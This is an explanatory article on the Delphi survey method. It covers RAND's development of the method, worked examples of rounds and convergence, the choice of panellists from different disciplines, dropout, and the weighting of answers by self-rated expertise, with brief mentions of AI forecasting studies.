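# Delphi panels across disciplines in technology foresight and AI futures

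## What a Delphi study is and how RAND developed it

A Delphi study is a survey in which a panel of people, usually experts, anonymously answer the same questions more than once. After each round, the organisers send the whole panel a summary of the answers and invite everyone to revise their own. Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues developed the method in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that worked largely for the US Air Force. The name comes from the Greek oracle at Delphi.

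The people who answer the questionnaire are called panellists. A facilitator (one person or a team) writes the questions, summarises the answers and decides what the panel sees. Each pass of the questionnaire is called a round. Feedback is what the panellists see of the group's earlier answers, which may be statistics, the written reasons people gave (their rationales), or both.

The method spread slowly at first. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, counted 19,831 English-language journal articles that used or discussed it up to May 2022, only 12 of them from the 1960s. Nearly two-thirds of the total appeared in medical journals, where panels decide, for example, which outcomes a clinical trial should measure. Science and technology journals account for about 15 per cent. But technology forecasting first made the method widely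 known, and researchers now apply it to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and to the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.

### Four features and the faults of committees

Decision-makers who ask several experts a hard question usually get different answers. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) thought it plainly dangerous to rely on a single adviser. He thought having the experts meet until they agreed was nearly as bad, because psychologists had documented faults in committees over the previous two decades. Each feature of a Delphi study addresses one of those faults.

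Delphi uses anonymity to limit the influence of dominant members. The person who talks most tends to sway a meeting, but in the studies Dalkey relied on, influence over the group had no significant correlation with competence. Panellists who answer privately cannot tell whose view is whose, so rank and fluency matter less. However, panellists often want to know something about the others to make sense of their answers (Khodyakov, 2023), so some later versions of the method add a discussion between rounds.

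Repeated rounds deal with stubbornness. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, lists among the faults of round-table discussion the unwillingness to change an opinion once one has voiced it in public. A second private answer costs nobody any face. (Dalkey treated the rounds as part of the feedback and so counted three features, where most current accounts count four.)

Controlled feedback is meant to cut what Dalkey called noise, the irrelevant or repetitive material that fills meetings. The facilitator passes on only a summary, which gives one person a good deal of power. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, a large collection of papers on the technique, write that two common reasons for failure are the facilitator imposing their own view of the problem on the panel and summarising its answers badly.

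The last feature is a statistical group answer. The facilitator calculates it from the individual answers, so panelists don't have to agree. Committees have to issue a common view, which encourages members to compromise. Dalkey regarded a spread of opinion in the final round of a Delphi study as normal.

Another claim by RAND's researchers is harder to accept. In a passage that Brown quotes, Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote that doing away with the committee reduces "the bandwagon effect of majority opinion". But every panellist still learns the majority view from the feedback, and anonymity hides only who holds it.

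These four features describe the classical form. Linstone and Turoff defined Delphi more loosely, as any way of structuring a group's communication that lets the group as a whole deal with a complex problem. Their definition also covers variants such as the Policy Delphi, which is designed to find disagreement, and real-time Delphi, which has no rounds.

### One question through three rounds

In this invented example, a facilitator asks seven panellists in what year driverless taxis will first carry more than half of all taxi passengers in the United States.

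| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticist | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Software engineer | 2032 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Economist | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |
| Transport planner | 2038 | 2038 | 2038 |
| Insurer | 2045 | 2042 | 2040 |
| Sociologist | 2055 | 2050 | 2044 |
| Lawyer | 2080 | 2080 | 2048 |
| **Median** | 2038 | 2038 | 2038 |
| **Interquartile range** | 2032–2055 | 2034–2050 | 2035–2044 |

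After the first round the facilitator puts the seven answers in order and takes the middle one, 2038, as the median. Three panellists chose an earlier year and three a later one. The average would be about 2045, because the lawyer's 2080 pulls it up. If the lawyer had written 2200, the average would have risen to 2062 but the median would still have been 2038. The facilitator also calculates the interquartile range (IQR), the span that holds the middle half of the answers. By a common convention, the ends of the range for seven answers are the second and the sixth, which gives 2032 to 2055, or 23 years.

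In the second round, everyone sees the median and the IQR and may answer again. The facilitator asks the roboticist and the lawyer to explain their answers because both fell outside the range. The roboticist writes that the cars already carry passengers in several cities and that their cost is falling. The lawyer replies that the courts have not settled who is liable when nobody is driving, and that a car with a human supervisor watching from a control room is not driverless. The lawyer stays at 2080. The insurer and the sociologist move a few years closer to the median and give no reason, because the facilitator did not ask them for one. The IQR is now 16 years.

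For the third round, the facilitator circulates both rationales and clarifies that cars under remote supervision count. The lawyer drops to 2048, and the roboticist, who had not given liability much thought, moves to 2035. The facilitator reports a group answer of 2038 with an IQR of nine years. This narrowing from 23 years to nine is called convergence, regardless of its cause.

The range in the invented example shrinks by seven years each time, but Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most of the narrowing in RAND's experiments came between the first and second rounds. RAND's usual design also had a fourth round. Brown illustrates this design with a question about the world's population in 2000. The second round collected reasons for low estimates (better use of birth control, rising prosperity) and for high ones (medical advances, slow acceptance of birth control).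 In the third, panellists said which reasons they found unconvincing and why. In the fourth, they saw a summary of the counter-arguments and gave a final figure.

Dalkey writes that the facilitator usually asks for a justification only from panellists whose answers are far from the median. Panellists can therefore stay near the median, or move towards it, without giving a reason.

### The bombing experiment

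RAND's work on pooled judgment began with the Air Force. Khodyakov and colleagues trace it to a "Prediction Study" that RAND conceived in 1948 to forecast more reliably how technology would affect warfare. The study later became Project Delphi, whose best-known experiment took place in the early 1950s, about ten years before RAND released the results. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that they aimed to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts.

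The panellists had to think as a Soviet strategic planner would, choose the best set of industrial targets in the United States, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut the country's munitions output by a given amount. Linstone and Turoff explain that the alternative was a long and expensive collection of data, followed by computer models almost too large for the machines of the time. Even then, the results would have depended on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy. If judgment was going to dominate the answer anyway, researchers might as well collect it directly and with some care.

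Brown reports that seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. After the first, the facilitators interviewed each expert and asked him to explain the reasoning behind his estimate and break it down by industry. They interviewed the experts again after the third questionnaire to clear up ambiguities. In the first round, the highest estimate of the number of bombs was about 100 times the lowest. By the last round, the ratio had fallen to about three to one.

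The estimates converged strikingly, but there was no true answer to compare the final figure with. The experiment could therefore show that the estimates came closer together, but not that they became more accurate. The experts also chose quite different targets, with only the steel industry on all seven lists, so similar numbers did not necessarily mean similar plans. The exercise also gave insight into how the experts reasoned. Dalkey thought one of its most valuable by-products was the skeleton of a model, which researchers later worked out in detail.

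### Expert judgment as evidence

Estimates of this sort did not look much like science as the people who collected them had learned to understand it. Rescher (2005), in *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy*, recalls that he, Helmer and Dalkey all came to RAND as logicians. Helmer had begun his doctorate in Berlin under Hans Reichenbach and later assisted Rudolf Carnap in Chicago, and Dalkey wrote his thesis under Reichenbach. Reichenbach and Carnap were leading logical empiricists, members of a movement that took the exact sciences as its model of knowledge. A common view in that movement was that explanation and prediction have the same form. Both derive an event from general laws and the circumstances, and they differ only in whether the event has already happened.

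Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (library catalogues list Helmer under the longer name), accepted this for the exact sciences but denied it for the inexact ones, which they took to include engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, an article on Helmer's thought, separates the position into four theses. First, social science and the study of the future have only quasi-laws, rough generalisations that allow exceptions, but researchers can use these much as a physicist uses laws. Second, a prediction does not need a strict logical derivation. Third, it follows that the conditions for a good prediction differ from those for a good explanation. Fourth, a forecaster may draw on local, personal or tacit knowledge, the sort an expert has but cannot spell out.

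An experienced doctor can often predict which patients will recover, even though no law of medicine entails the prediction and the doctor may struggle to explain it. If such predictions are usually right, it would be odd to reject them just because they can't be derived from a law. Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher concluded that inexact fields should develop tools made for prediction, including the systematic use of expert judgment, simulation and gaming.

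The argument supports treating judgment as evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular judgment is good. People trust the doctor because the doctor has a record of patients who did or did not recover. A panel that forecasts events fifty years away has no such record. The argument by itself also gives no reason to prefer a group that answers in several rounds to one good expert. Rescher dates the work behind the paper to 1954–55, so the philosophy came after the bombing experiment.

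### Out of the defence world

Delphi reached a wide public through a later RAND study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which looked ten to fifty years ahead, with an emphasis on science and technology. Gordon and Helmer gave a practical argument for asking experts. Governments already plan decades ahead when they build schools, renew cities or order weapons, but nobody has a theory that can forecast that far. Planners rely on intuition whether they admit it or not, so somebody should at least gather that intuition systematically, from people who know the field.

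Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, and six were Europeans. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, and averaged 14 or 15 replies per round. The science panel first proposed breakthroughs that it thought both needed and feasible, which the facilitators reduced to 49 items. The panellists then estimated the probability that each breakthrough would happen in each of a series of periods, and the facilitators used these estimates to work out the year by which each panellist gave it an even chance. The forecast for each item was the median and quartiles of those years.

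Linstone and Turoff credit this study with bringing the method to people outside defence. Aerospace companies, which had to commit research money years in advance, took it up early. Brown describes an exercise at the engineering company TRW in which 27 technologists listed about 400 expected technical events, with dates, for the firm's planners. Linstone and Turoff estimate that there had been at least 100 Delphi studies by 1969, the largest of which was Japanese.

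### What convergence leaves open

One item in the 1964 study shows how hard it can be to interpret a narrowing range of estimates. The science panel was asked about drugs that control personality. Its median date for an even chance was 2050 at first, then 2000, then 1983, and the upper quartile fell from 2050 to 2033 and then to 2000. The experts may have persuaded one another, but the wording of the question and the membership of the panel also changed between rounds. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the early spread came partly from different readings of the question, so they reworded it twice. The first version mentioned only personality control drugs. The last specified that the drugs had to be non-narcotic and other than alcohol, and their use widespread and socially accepted. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the answers.

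People from different fields can disagree for at least three reasons. They may know different things, as the roboticist and the lawyer did in the invented taxi panel, and exchanging rationales can remove that difference. They may use a word differently. Much of the lawyer's distance from the others came from the word "driverless", and a clearer question can remove a difference of that kind. Or they may want different things. If the sociologist thinks that cities ought to protect taxi drivers' jobs, that view may affect a forecast of what cities will do, and it will certainly affect any answer about what they should do. It is much less clear that exchanging rationales or clarifying the question should remove a difference in values. If answers to a question about values converge, somebody may simply have given way.

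Dalkey named three causes that were "clearly at work" when a panel converged: social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information passing between panellists. He said that nobody could yet tell how much each contributed. In one RAND experiment with twenty almanac questions, a control group of 11 people answered a second time without feedback. On 18 of the questions, their answers converged about as much as those of the 23 people who had received feedback. Linstone and Turoff warn that when a facilitator ignores disagreement, discouraged dissenters drop out and the remaining panellists produce an "artificial consensus".

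In the taxi panel, the lawyer moved from 2080 to 2048 after a correction to the question, and the roboticist made his last change after learning a point of law. The insurer moved from 2045 to 2040 and never said why. He may have reconsidered, learned something from the lawyer, or disliked standing apart from the group. The IQR would be nine years whichever reason was true.

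## Choosing panellists from different disciplines

The invented taxi panel drew seven people from seven fields. The argument for mixing fields is that people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. The drawback is that seven roboticists would have been easier to recruit, and all of them would have known more about driverless cars than the sociologist did.

Roboticists may follow sensor prices closely but pay little attention to liability law. Some will still guess too early and others too late for individual reasons, and averaging their answers cancels most of those errors. But if they all forget to allow for years of delay in the courts, averaging won't correct that. Lawyers also overlook things, though probably not the same things as roboticists.

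### How many independent judgments a panel contains

A simple formula shows how much shared error costs. Take n panellists whose errors are of the same typical size, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If the variance of one person's error is s², the variance of the error in the group's average is (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). With independent errors it would be just s²/n. The panel's average is therefore only as reliable as the average of this many independent judgments:

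n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty panellists are worth about seven independent ones when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.1, and about three when r is 0.3. Adding more people of the same kind helps very little. At r = 0.3, a hundred panellists are worth 3.3 independent ones, which is almost the maximum (1/r) for a panel of any size.

Mixing fields helps because it lowers the average correlation, r. Suppose that ten of the twenty panellists are roboticists and ten are lawyers, with a correlation of 0.3 within each field and none between them. Then r falls to 0.14 and the effective number rises to 5.4. With five people from each of four fields, the effective number is about nine. Real fields are unlikely to be this independent, because people in different fields read the same newspapers.

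The formula also assumes that everyone's errors are equally large, but a lawyer's guess about sensors may be much worse than a roboticist's. In the example with two fields, the mixed panel is more accurate than twenty roboticists only if the lawyers' typical error is less than about 1.6 times the roboticists'. Nobody can check this for a forecast decades ahead, because measuring the size of the errors or their correlation requires knowing the outcomes.

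When panellists see each other's answers, their errors become more alike and r rises. If they have learned something true, their errors also shrink, and the group's answer may well be more accurate. If they have only moved towards the majority, the panel has lost some independence without learning anything. *The art in policy Delphi practice* (Vicente Oliva, 2026) lists both independence and diversity among the conditions for a wise crowd. Some of the 164 Policy Delphi studies it reviews had more than 1,000 panellists, but their organisers rarely explained how they had kept them independent.

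### How the mix sets the median

When a panel divides into two camps, a small change in its membership can move the median forecast by many years. Suppose that on a panel of twenty, every engineer says 2032 and every social scientist says 2045. With twelve engineers and eight social scientists, the median is 2032. Replacing four of the engineers with social scientists moves it 13 years, to 2045, although neither group has changed its view. The average moves by less than three years, from about 2037 to 2040. Real answers overlap more than these do, so the jump in the median is usually smaller.

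The mix of disciplines also affects who has to give reasons. If a panel has four social scientists and sixteen engineers who all answer 2032, both ends of the interquartile range are 2032. A facilitator who asks only people outside the range to explain their answers will then hear only from the social scientists.

Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 studies, warn that unequal groups can bias the result towards the largest one, and that published studies often leave the ratio between groups unclear. A panel balanced by profession can still be uneven in other ways. *Identifying tests to evaluate in a diagnostic accuracy study*, a Delphi study on vertigo, had seven general practitioners, seven ear, nose and throat specialists and six neurologists, but eleven of the twenty worked in the Netherlands. The researchers therefore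 compared the first-round choices of the nine others with those of the full panel. Any facilitator could use the same simple check for disciplines.

### Which differences between people matter

Mixed panels are now normal in health research. Only 6 per cent of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed had a panel from a single group, and about a quarter included patients or other people affected by the question. Schifano and Niederberger also note that mixed panels reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones. This is a problem if consensus is the measure of success, because the easiest way to increase it is to invite people who already agree. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, call agreement that results from a shared background an artificial consensus.

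Experts' views can differ by employer as well as by discipline. *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight* (Förster and von der Gracht, 2014) compared the numerical answers and written comments of panellists from inside a company with those of outsiders, and found several significant differences. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) pooled three sets of expert estimates, collected without Delphi's repeated rounds. Public-sector experts forecast costs 14 per cent higher than academics did, and industry experts 32 per cent higher. A panel drawn only from universities would therefore have given lower cost forecasts than a mixed one.

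Panellists' values can also affect how they answer. Spickermann, Zimmermann and von der Gracht (2014), in *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*, ran a real-time Policy Delphi on the future of journeys that combine several means of transport. They distinguished surface-level diversity, such as age, from deep-level diversity, such as values, and examined which traits were associated with a tendency to choose the ends of the answer scale. Values significantly influenced this tendency. Expertise mattered mainly in combination with other traits, and the effect of environmental values depended on age. Two transport economists with identical CVs might therefore give quite different answers, and a facilitator who had recorded only their discipline would not know why.

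These three studies are good evidence that the choice of panellists changes the answers. They do not show that a mixed panel is more accurate. Testing that would require questions with known outcomes.

### Deciding who is an expert and finding them

Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, advise organisers to fix their criteria for expertise in advance, such as years of work, occupation, academic degree or number of publications. Each criterion favours some experts over others. Publication counts favour academics, for example, and at least one member of the vertigo panel had no international publications on the subject. In their own survey of 110 experts on how COVID-19 would affect European football, Beiderbeck and colleagues also asked panellists about their optimism and current mood, because they suspected that both affect forecasts.

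A mixed panel will include people who know little about parts of the question. Vicente Oliva thinks that including people without substantial expertise is counterproductive unless the organisers brief them first, but warns that a briefing can turn into indoctrination. If the facilitator of the taxi panel sends the sociologist ten pages on driverless cars written by the roboticist, the sociologist may become better informed or may just adopt the roboticist's views.

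Organisers find most panellists by inviting people who meet their criteria, as 78 per cent of the health studies did. In 29 per cent, panellists referred the organisers to others, and 12 per cent used open calls, to which people nominate themselves. Many studies combined methods. Referral is convenient in a field with no membership list, but experts tend to recommend people they know. For *Core principles of evolutionary medicine*, a Delphi study in a field that spans biology, anthropology and medicine, researchers asked six recognised experts for nominations. Five replied with 35 nominations, naming only 24 different people. The researchers then added 32 names of their own to make the panel more diverse.

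Organisers are also drawn to people in their own circle. Beiderbeck and colleagues approached 21 experts for preparatory interviews, partly through personal contacts, and 71 per cent responded. The response rate for the survey itself was 16.2 per cent. They recommend using contacts because it saves time, but warn that people in a close network may think alike.

An open call reaches people outside the network but lets the most interested select themselves. A lawyer who expects driverless taxis within five years has an obvious reason to join a panel on them, while one who thinks the subject is hype may well not respond.

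### Panel size and refusals

Published advice on panel size varies widely. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues collected recommendations that include 5 to 20 panellists, 15 to 60, and no more than 50. One source suggests 15 to 30 for uniform panels, and another suggests only 5 to 10 for mixed ones, which would leave many disciplines with a single representative. In the health studies, the median panel had 31 people in the first round. National technology surveys are much larger, with 4,309 participants in one Japanese exercise and 5,450 in a Korean one.

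Panellists in large, varied groups have a lot to read. Belton and colleagues tested whether the amount becomes too much, using 252 people recruited online and ten short-term questions about the news. Each person answered yes or no, then saw 6 to 18 answers with rationales, presented as if from the other members of a group of 7 to 19, and could revise their own answer. The answers shown came from an earlier survey, and two-thirds of them always contradicted the participant's. In the low-diversity groups, everyone on the same side gave the same argument in different words, while in the high-diversity groups each side had three different arguments.

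Group size had no significant effect on how demanding people found the task. Diversity made a difference only in groups of 19, where people who faced varied arguments rated the task about seven points more demanding on a 100-point scale. They may have coped by skimming, since high-diversity groups of 19 took 47 minutes on average, compared with 58 minutes for high-diversity groups of 13. But the times were erratic, and the participants were members of the public answering simple questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a busy economist would handle forty paragraphs about robotics.

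Whatever panel size the organisers choose, most of the people they invite may decline. Beiderbeck and colleagues suggest planning for a response rate of 10 per cent. Small studies can do better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) sought experts in economics and in technology or AI forecasting, and recruited 15 of the 32 people invited.

Refusals distort a panel's results most when refusal rates differ by field. Suppose the organisers invite a hundred engineers and a hundred social scientists, and twelve engineers and eight social scientists accept. This is the panel from the earlier example, with a median of 2032. If eight engineers and twelve social scientists had accepted the same invitations, the median would have been 2045.

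### Who drops out

People also leave between rounds. Among the health studies whose panels did not grow, the last round was on average 19 per cent smaller than the first, and few of the published reports examined why people left. Belton and colleagues cite recent work that supports Linstone and Turoff's warning about dissenters. It found that dissenters are the most likely to leave when many people drop out.

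When panellists drop out between rounds, a panel's answers can converge without anyone changing their own. If the sociologist and the lawyer had left the taxi panel after the first round and the other five had repeated their answers, the median would have dropped from 2038 to 2034 and the interquartile range from 23 years to 10.5. The two departures would account for the whole change, but a reader who saw only those figures might wrongly conclude that the panel had learned something or that its members had given way to the majority.

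The panellists who take part in every round of a Delphi study can differ in make-up from the full panel. *Development of a self-administered early inflammatory arthritis detection tool* had 181 participants over three rounds, including 25 patient advocates. Only 48 people took part in every round, and just one of them was a patient advocate, even though the tool was for patients to use. Some of the others had joined late, so dropout does not explain the whole difference.

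The simplest remedy for dropout is to keep inviting everyone, including people who missed a round. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which this gave a response rate of 61 per cent, against 46 per cent when the organisers invited only those who had answered the previous round. Organisers can also compare the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed, and recalculate the first-round median and range using only those who stayed. Any narrowing from that recalculated range comes from panellists who revised their answers.

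### Reporting answers by discipline

Organisers can avoid much of the problem with the panel mix by publishing a median for each discipline. In the example of engineers and social scientists, the two medians are 2032 and 2045 whether the panel is split 60/40 or 40/60. Readers can then decide how much weight to give each group. Averaging the two medians would give about 2038, which no panellist chose.

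Separate figures for each discipline also show which group changed its estimates, which a single median and range for the whole panel cannot. If the engineers move from 2032 to 2037 and the social scientists from 2045 to 2039, each group may have learned from the other. If the engineers stay at 2032 and the social scientists move to 2033, it looks more like a minority yielding to the majority, although the engineers may have had the better arguments. The panellists' rationales would help to distinguish these explanations.

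Some organisers put different kinds of experts on separate panels from the start. *Non-cognitive abilities of exceptional software engineers* (2019) used three panels, for technical experts, business experts and academics, and limited each to 10 to 18 members.

Comparing disciplines requires a large panel, because Beiderbeck and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 people in each group before testing for differences between groups. A panel with 20 people from each of four disciplines has 80 members. At a response rate of 10 per cent, recruiting them takes 800 invitations, and some fields have fewer experts than that. In a group of five sociologists, the median is one person's answer, and replacing that person might shift it by a decade. If the panel has only one lawyer, reporting a separate figure for lawyers would also end that person's anonymity. Organisers can merge small groups into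 larger ones, such as "technical" and "non-technical", but a merged median hides differences within the group, such as between a lawyer's forecast of 2080 and an insurer's of 2045.

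## Weighting answers by self-rated expertise

When a panel reports a separate median for each discipline, readers have to decide which group knows more. A facilitator who wants a single answer has to make that judgment, and the easiest way is to ask panellists to rate their own knowledge of each question. The facilitator can then weight each answer by the panellist's rating, keep only the answers of people who rate themselves highest, or let panellists skip questions outside their field.

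RAND tried several kinds of self-rating, which Dalkey listed in 1967. Panellists ranked the questions by their own competence to answer them, stated how confident they were in an answer, or compared their confidence with that of a reference group. In the design Brown describes, panellists looked through the whole set of questions and rated each from 1 to 4, with 1 for those they felt most competent to answer. They could change their ratings in the last round, after seeing the group's answers. By then, a panellist who had seen that his answer was far from the median might well have felt less expert, and rating himself less competent would give the majority even more weight.

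### What the weights do to a forecast

If panellist i gives the answer xᵢ and a self-rating of wᵢ, the weighted mean is the sum of each rating times its answer, divided by the sum of the ratings:

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose three engineers forecast 2030, 2032 and 2034 for some technology and rate their expertise 5 out of 5, while three economists forecast 2045, 2050 and 2055 and rate theirs 2. The plain mean is 2041. Weighting each forecast by its self-rating moves the mean to about 2037, because each engineer's forecast has two and a half times the weight of each economist's.

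The table shows what happens if the economists give themselves higher ratings but keep the same forecasts. The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of the ratings, counted from the earliest forecast, passes half the sum of all the ratings.

| Economists' self-rating | Weighted mean | Weighted median | Mean of the top-rated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2037 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 4 | 2040 | 2034 | 2032 |
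| 5 | 2041 | 2039.5 | 2041 |

The most drastic option is to count only the panelists who rate their own expertise highest. If the economists rated themselves 5 instead of 4, the forecast would move by nine years.

The numbers on the scale are also arbitrary. A rating of 4 means more knowledge than a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the engineers would have 4 and the economists 1, and the weighted mean would be about 2036. When errors are independent and no group leans early or late, the weighted mean is most accurate if each person's weight is inversely proportional to the square of their typical error. Weights of 5 and 2 are then right if the economists' typical error is about 1.6 times the engineers', but panelists are unlikely to have such a ratio in mind when they rate themselves.

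Skipping a question amounts to a weight of zero. In a forecasting exercise that TRW finished in 1968, a computer showed each participant only the questions in his own field. A 2025 Delphi study of AI risks had experts rate only the domains they knew. This keeps out wild guesses, but panellists have to decide what lies outside their field before they see anyone's reasons. The lawyer on the taxi panel might easily have skipped a question about driverless cars as a matter for engineers, and nobody would then have raised liability.

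### RAND's tests of self-rating

The almanac experiment with 23 RAND staff and a control group of 11 was also an early test of self-ratings. In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) describe computing a consensus using self-ratings of competence. They measured error as the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the group's median and the true answer, so an estimate of half the true figure counted as the same error as an estimate of double. By this measure, the people who received feedback were no more accurate in the second round than the control group.

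Three years later, Dalkey summed up RAND's experience with self-ratings. He reported that people's self-ratings generally did not correlate significantly with their performance, but that RAND could usually identify a more confident subgroup that did slightly but consistently better than the whole group. Both findings can hold because a relation too weak to show up reliably between individuals can still appear when several of them are averaged. In a thorough study for his 1966 dissertation, Robert Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic series. Selecting a subgroup helped only when the selection combined the students' ranking of the questions with their absolute confidence.

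A larger series of experiments in 1968 did not support selecting respondents by self-rating. Dalkey's 1969 report, *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, covers 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who answered about 350 questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In several experiments they also rated their confidence or competence, generally from 1 to 5. Dalkey expected those with high ratings to be more accurate than the total group, but in every case the results failed to confirm this. The correlation between individual ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another, so a facilitator could not have known in advance whether a group's ratings would indicate accuracy.

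In *The Delphi Method, III*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) then examined when selection does work. They divided people by self-rating into a more expert and a less expert subgroup, and found that choosing the more expert one could improve accuracy substantially if two conditions held. Both subgroups had to be large enough, which they took to mean at least seven people, and everyone in the higher subgroup had to rate themselves at least one point above everyone in the lower one on a five-point scale. Dalkey's 1969 report mentions no such conditions, which may be why its results were so much worse.

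The condition on size makes sense because discarding answers leaves the facilitator fewer to average. By the formula for the equivalent number of independent judgments, twenty panellists whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to about 6.9 independent ones, and seven are equivalent to about 4.4. The chosen seven therefore have to make errors about 20 per cent smaller than the panel's typical error to match the full panel. If they come from a single discipline, their errors probably correlate more strongly, and they need a bigger advantage.

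Few multidisciplinary panels would meet these conditions on every question. Self-rating was also easier in the experiment than it usually is. Brockhoff (1975) points out in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* that the RAND subjects could compare all the questions before rating themselves on each one, and that the questions were about facts rather than the future.

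### Which questions a panel knows about

Self-ratings did much better when averaged over a whole group. For pairs of 1968 groups that answered the same twenty questions, Dalkey correlated the two groups' average ratings across the questions. The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.81. The groups therefore agreed about which questions were hard, and they were largely right, because group error fell as the average rating rose. When a group's answers lay close together and its average rating was 3 or more, its median was typically off by a factor of only about 1.15.

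Groups that rated themselves as more expert also tended to make more accurate forecasts. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, had 151 UCLA students predict demographic, economic and political figures up to about six months ahead, and later obtained the correct answers to 32 of the 40 questions. The correlation between a group's average self-rating and its error was −0.60 for the forecasts, compared with −0.46 for almanac questions.

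A facilitator could use such averages to warn readers that a panel knows much more about the cost of sensors than about liability law. Weighting, however, requires a rating that separates panellists who know the answer from those who don't, and the RAND evidence that self-ratings do this is weak. *Group Judgment Technology*, Dalkey and Gerald Shure's summary of the research programme, describes the correlation between self-rated competence and accuracy as small but statistically significant. Even so, it lists selecting subgroups among the changes that improved accuracy more than anonymous feedback had.

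All these results come from RAND staff and students. In 1973 Brockhoff tested people on their own line of work. He put 32 employees of banks in Kiel into Delphi groups of 5, 7, 9 and 11 and asked them about interest rates, share prices and foreign trade. Half the questions concerned facts about six months old and half were forecasts, mostly for the next six months. Each person rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 on every question. The people who rated themselves highest did not make the smallest errors on either facts or forecasts. The relation between a group's typical rating and its error, which was clear at RAND, was significant only for forecasts, and only in two of the four Delphi groups.

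Brockhoff found that participants' self-ratings fitted their years in banking and the areas they had worked in. During face-to-face discussions of the same kind of question, participants occasionally settled a disputed point by appealing to years of experience. Weighting by self-rating might therefore bring back some of the deference to seniority that anonymity is meant to remove. Brockhoff's groups were small, and his questions were so specific that long experience may have been little help. But his result is consistent with psychological research, which has generally found only modest correlations between people's ratings of their own skill and their performance.

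### Experts who rate themselves highly and forecast early dates

Weighting can also make a forecast less accurate when the self-ratings are honest and accurate, if the people who know most about a technology share a bias. At a management conference in 1967, Helmer had 100 participants rate their own forecasting ability and kept the 23 who rated themselves highest. He asked them when fusion power would compete commercially with hydroelectric power. Their final median was 1990. The eight who considered themselves most expert said about 1987, and that became the group's answer, but fusion power was not close to commercial use in either year.

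That result came from one question in a demonstration, but national surveys had similar results. Tichy (2004), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used the German technology Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998 to ask whether top experts or a broader group should make such forecasts. The Austrian survey had about 3,200 respondents, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003). Tichy concluded that self-rating is an acceptable way to select experts, but that those who rated themselves highest tended to be too optimistic. He attributed this to their involvement in the technology and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a product and get people to adopt it.

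The purpose of the Austrian survey may have strengthened this tendency. According to *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* (Tichy, 2001), the survey looked for market niches that Austria could dominate within 15 years and deliberately drew on the people developing the relevant technologies. Many of them presumably wanted the technologies to succeed, so part of the optimism may be desirability bias. In 2004, nearly a decade of the 15 years remained, so it was too early to measure how far off the top experts were. Still, Tichy's explanation is plausible, because people who know how a device works may not know how long regulators, investors and customers will take.

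In the example with the engineers and economists, weighting moved the forecast four years earlier, closer to the view of the engineers, who would build the technology. If Tichy is right, this may have made the forecast worse. The economists' self-rating of 2 may accurately reflect their knowledge of engineering, but the delay they expect could come from something they know well, such as how slowly firms replace equipment. A single rating per question can't distinguish between these kinds of expertise. A facilitator could ask for one rating on whether the technology will work and another on how quickly people will adopt it, then weight the answers to each part separately.

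### Why a 4 in one field may be a 2 in another

People judge their own ability from several sources, including past experience and test results, but mainly by comparing themselves with other people, according to *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (2012). An economist who works alongside specialists in technology adoption may rate herself 2 on the subject, while an engineer whose colleagues have read no books about it may choose 4 after reading one. Both ratings could be honest even if the economist knows far more.

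The difficulty of a task also affects the comparison. *When good = better than average* describes an experiment by Moore and Kim (2003) in which people took either a very easy quiz, with an average score of 87 per cent, or a very hard one, with an average of 15 per cent. Those who took the easy quiz expected to beat other people, and those who took the hard one expected to do worse. They seem to have given too little thought to how easy or hard the quiz was for everyone else. Similarly, members of a field whose everyday problems feel manageable may all rate themselves highly, while members of a field that works on questions with no clear answers, as much of sociology does, may all choose low numbers.

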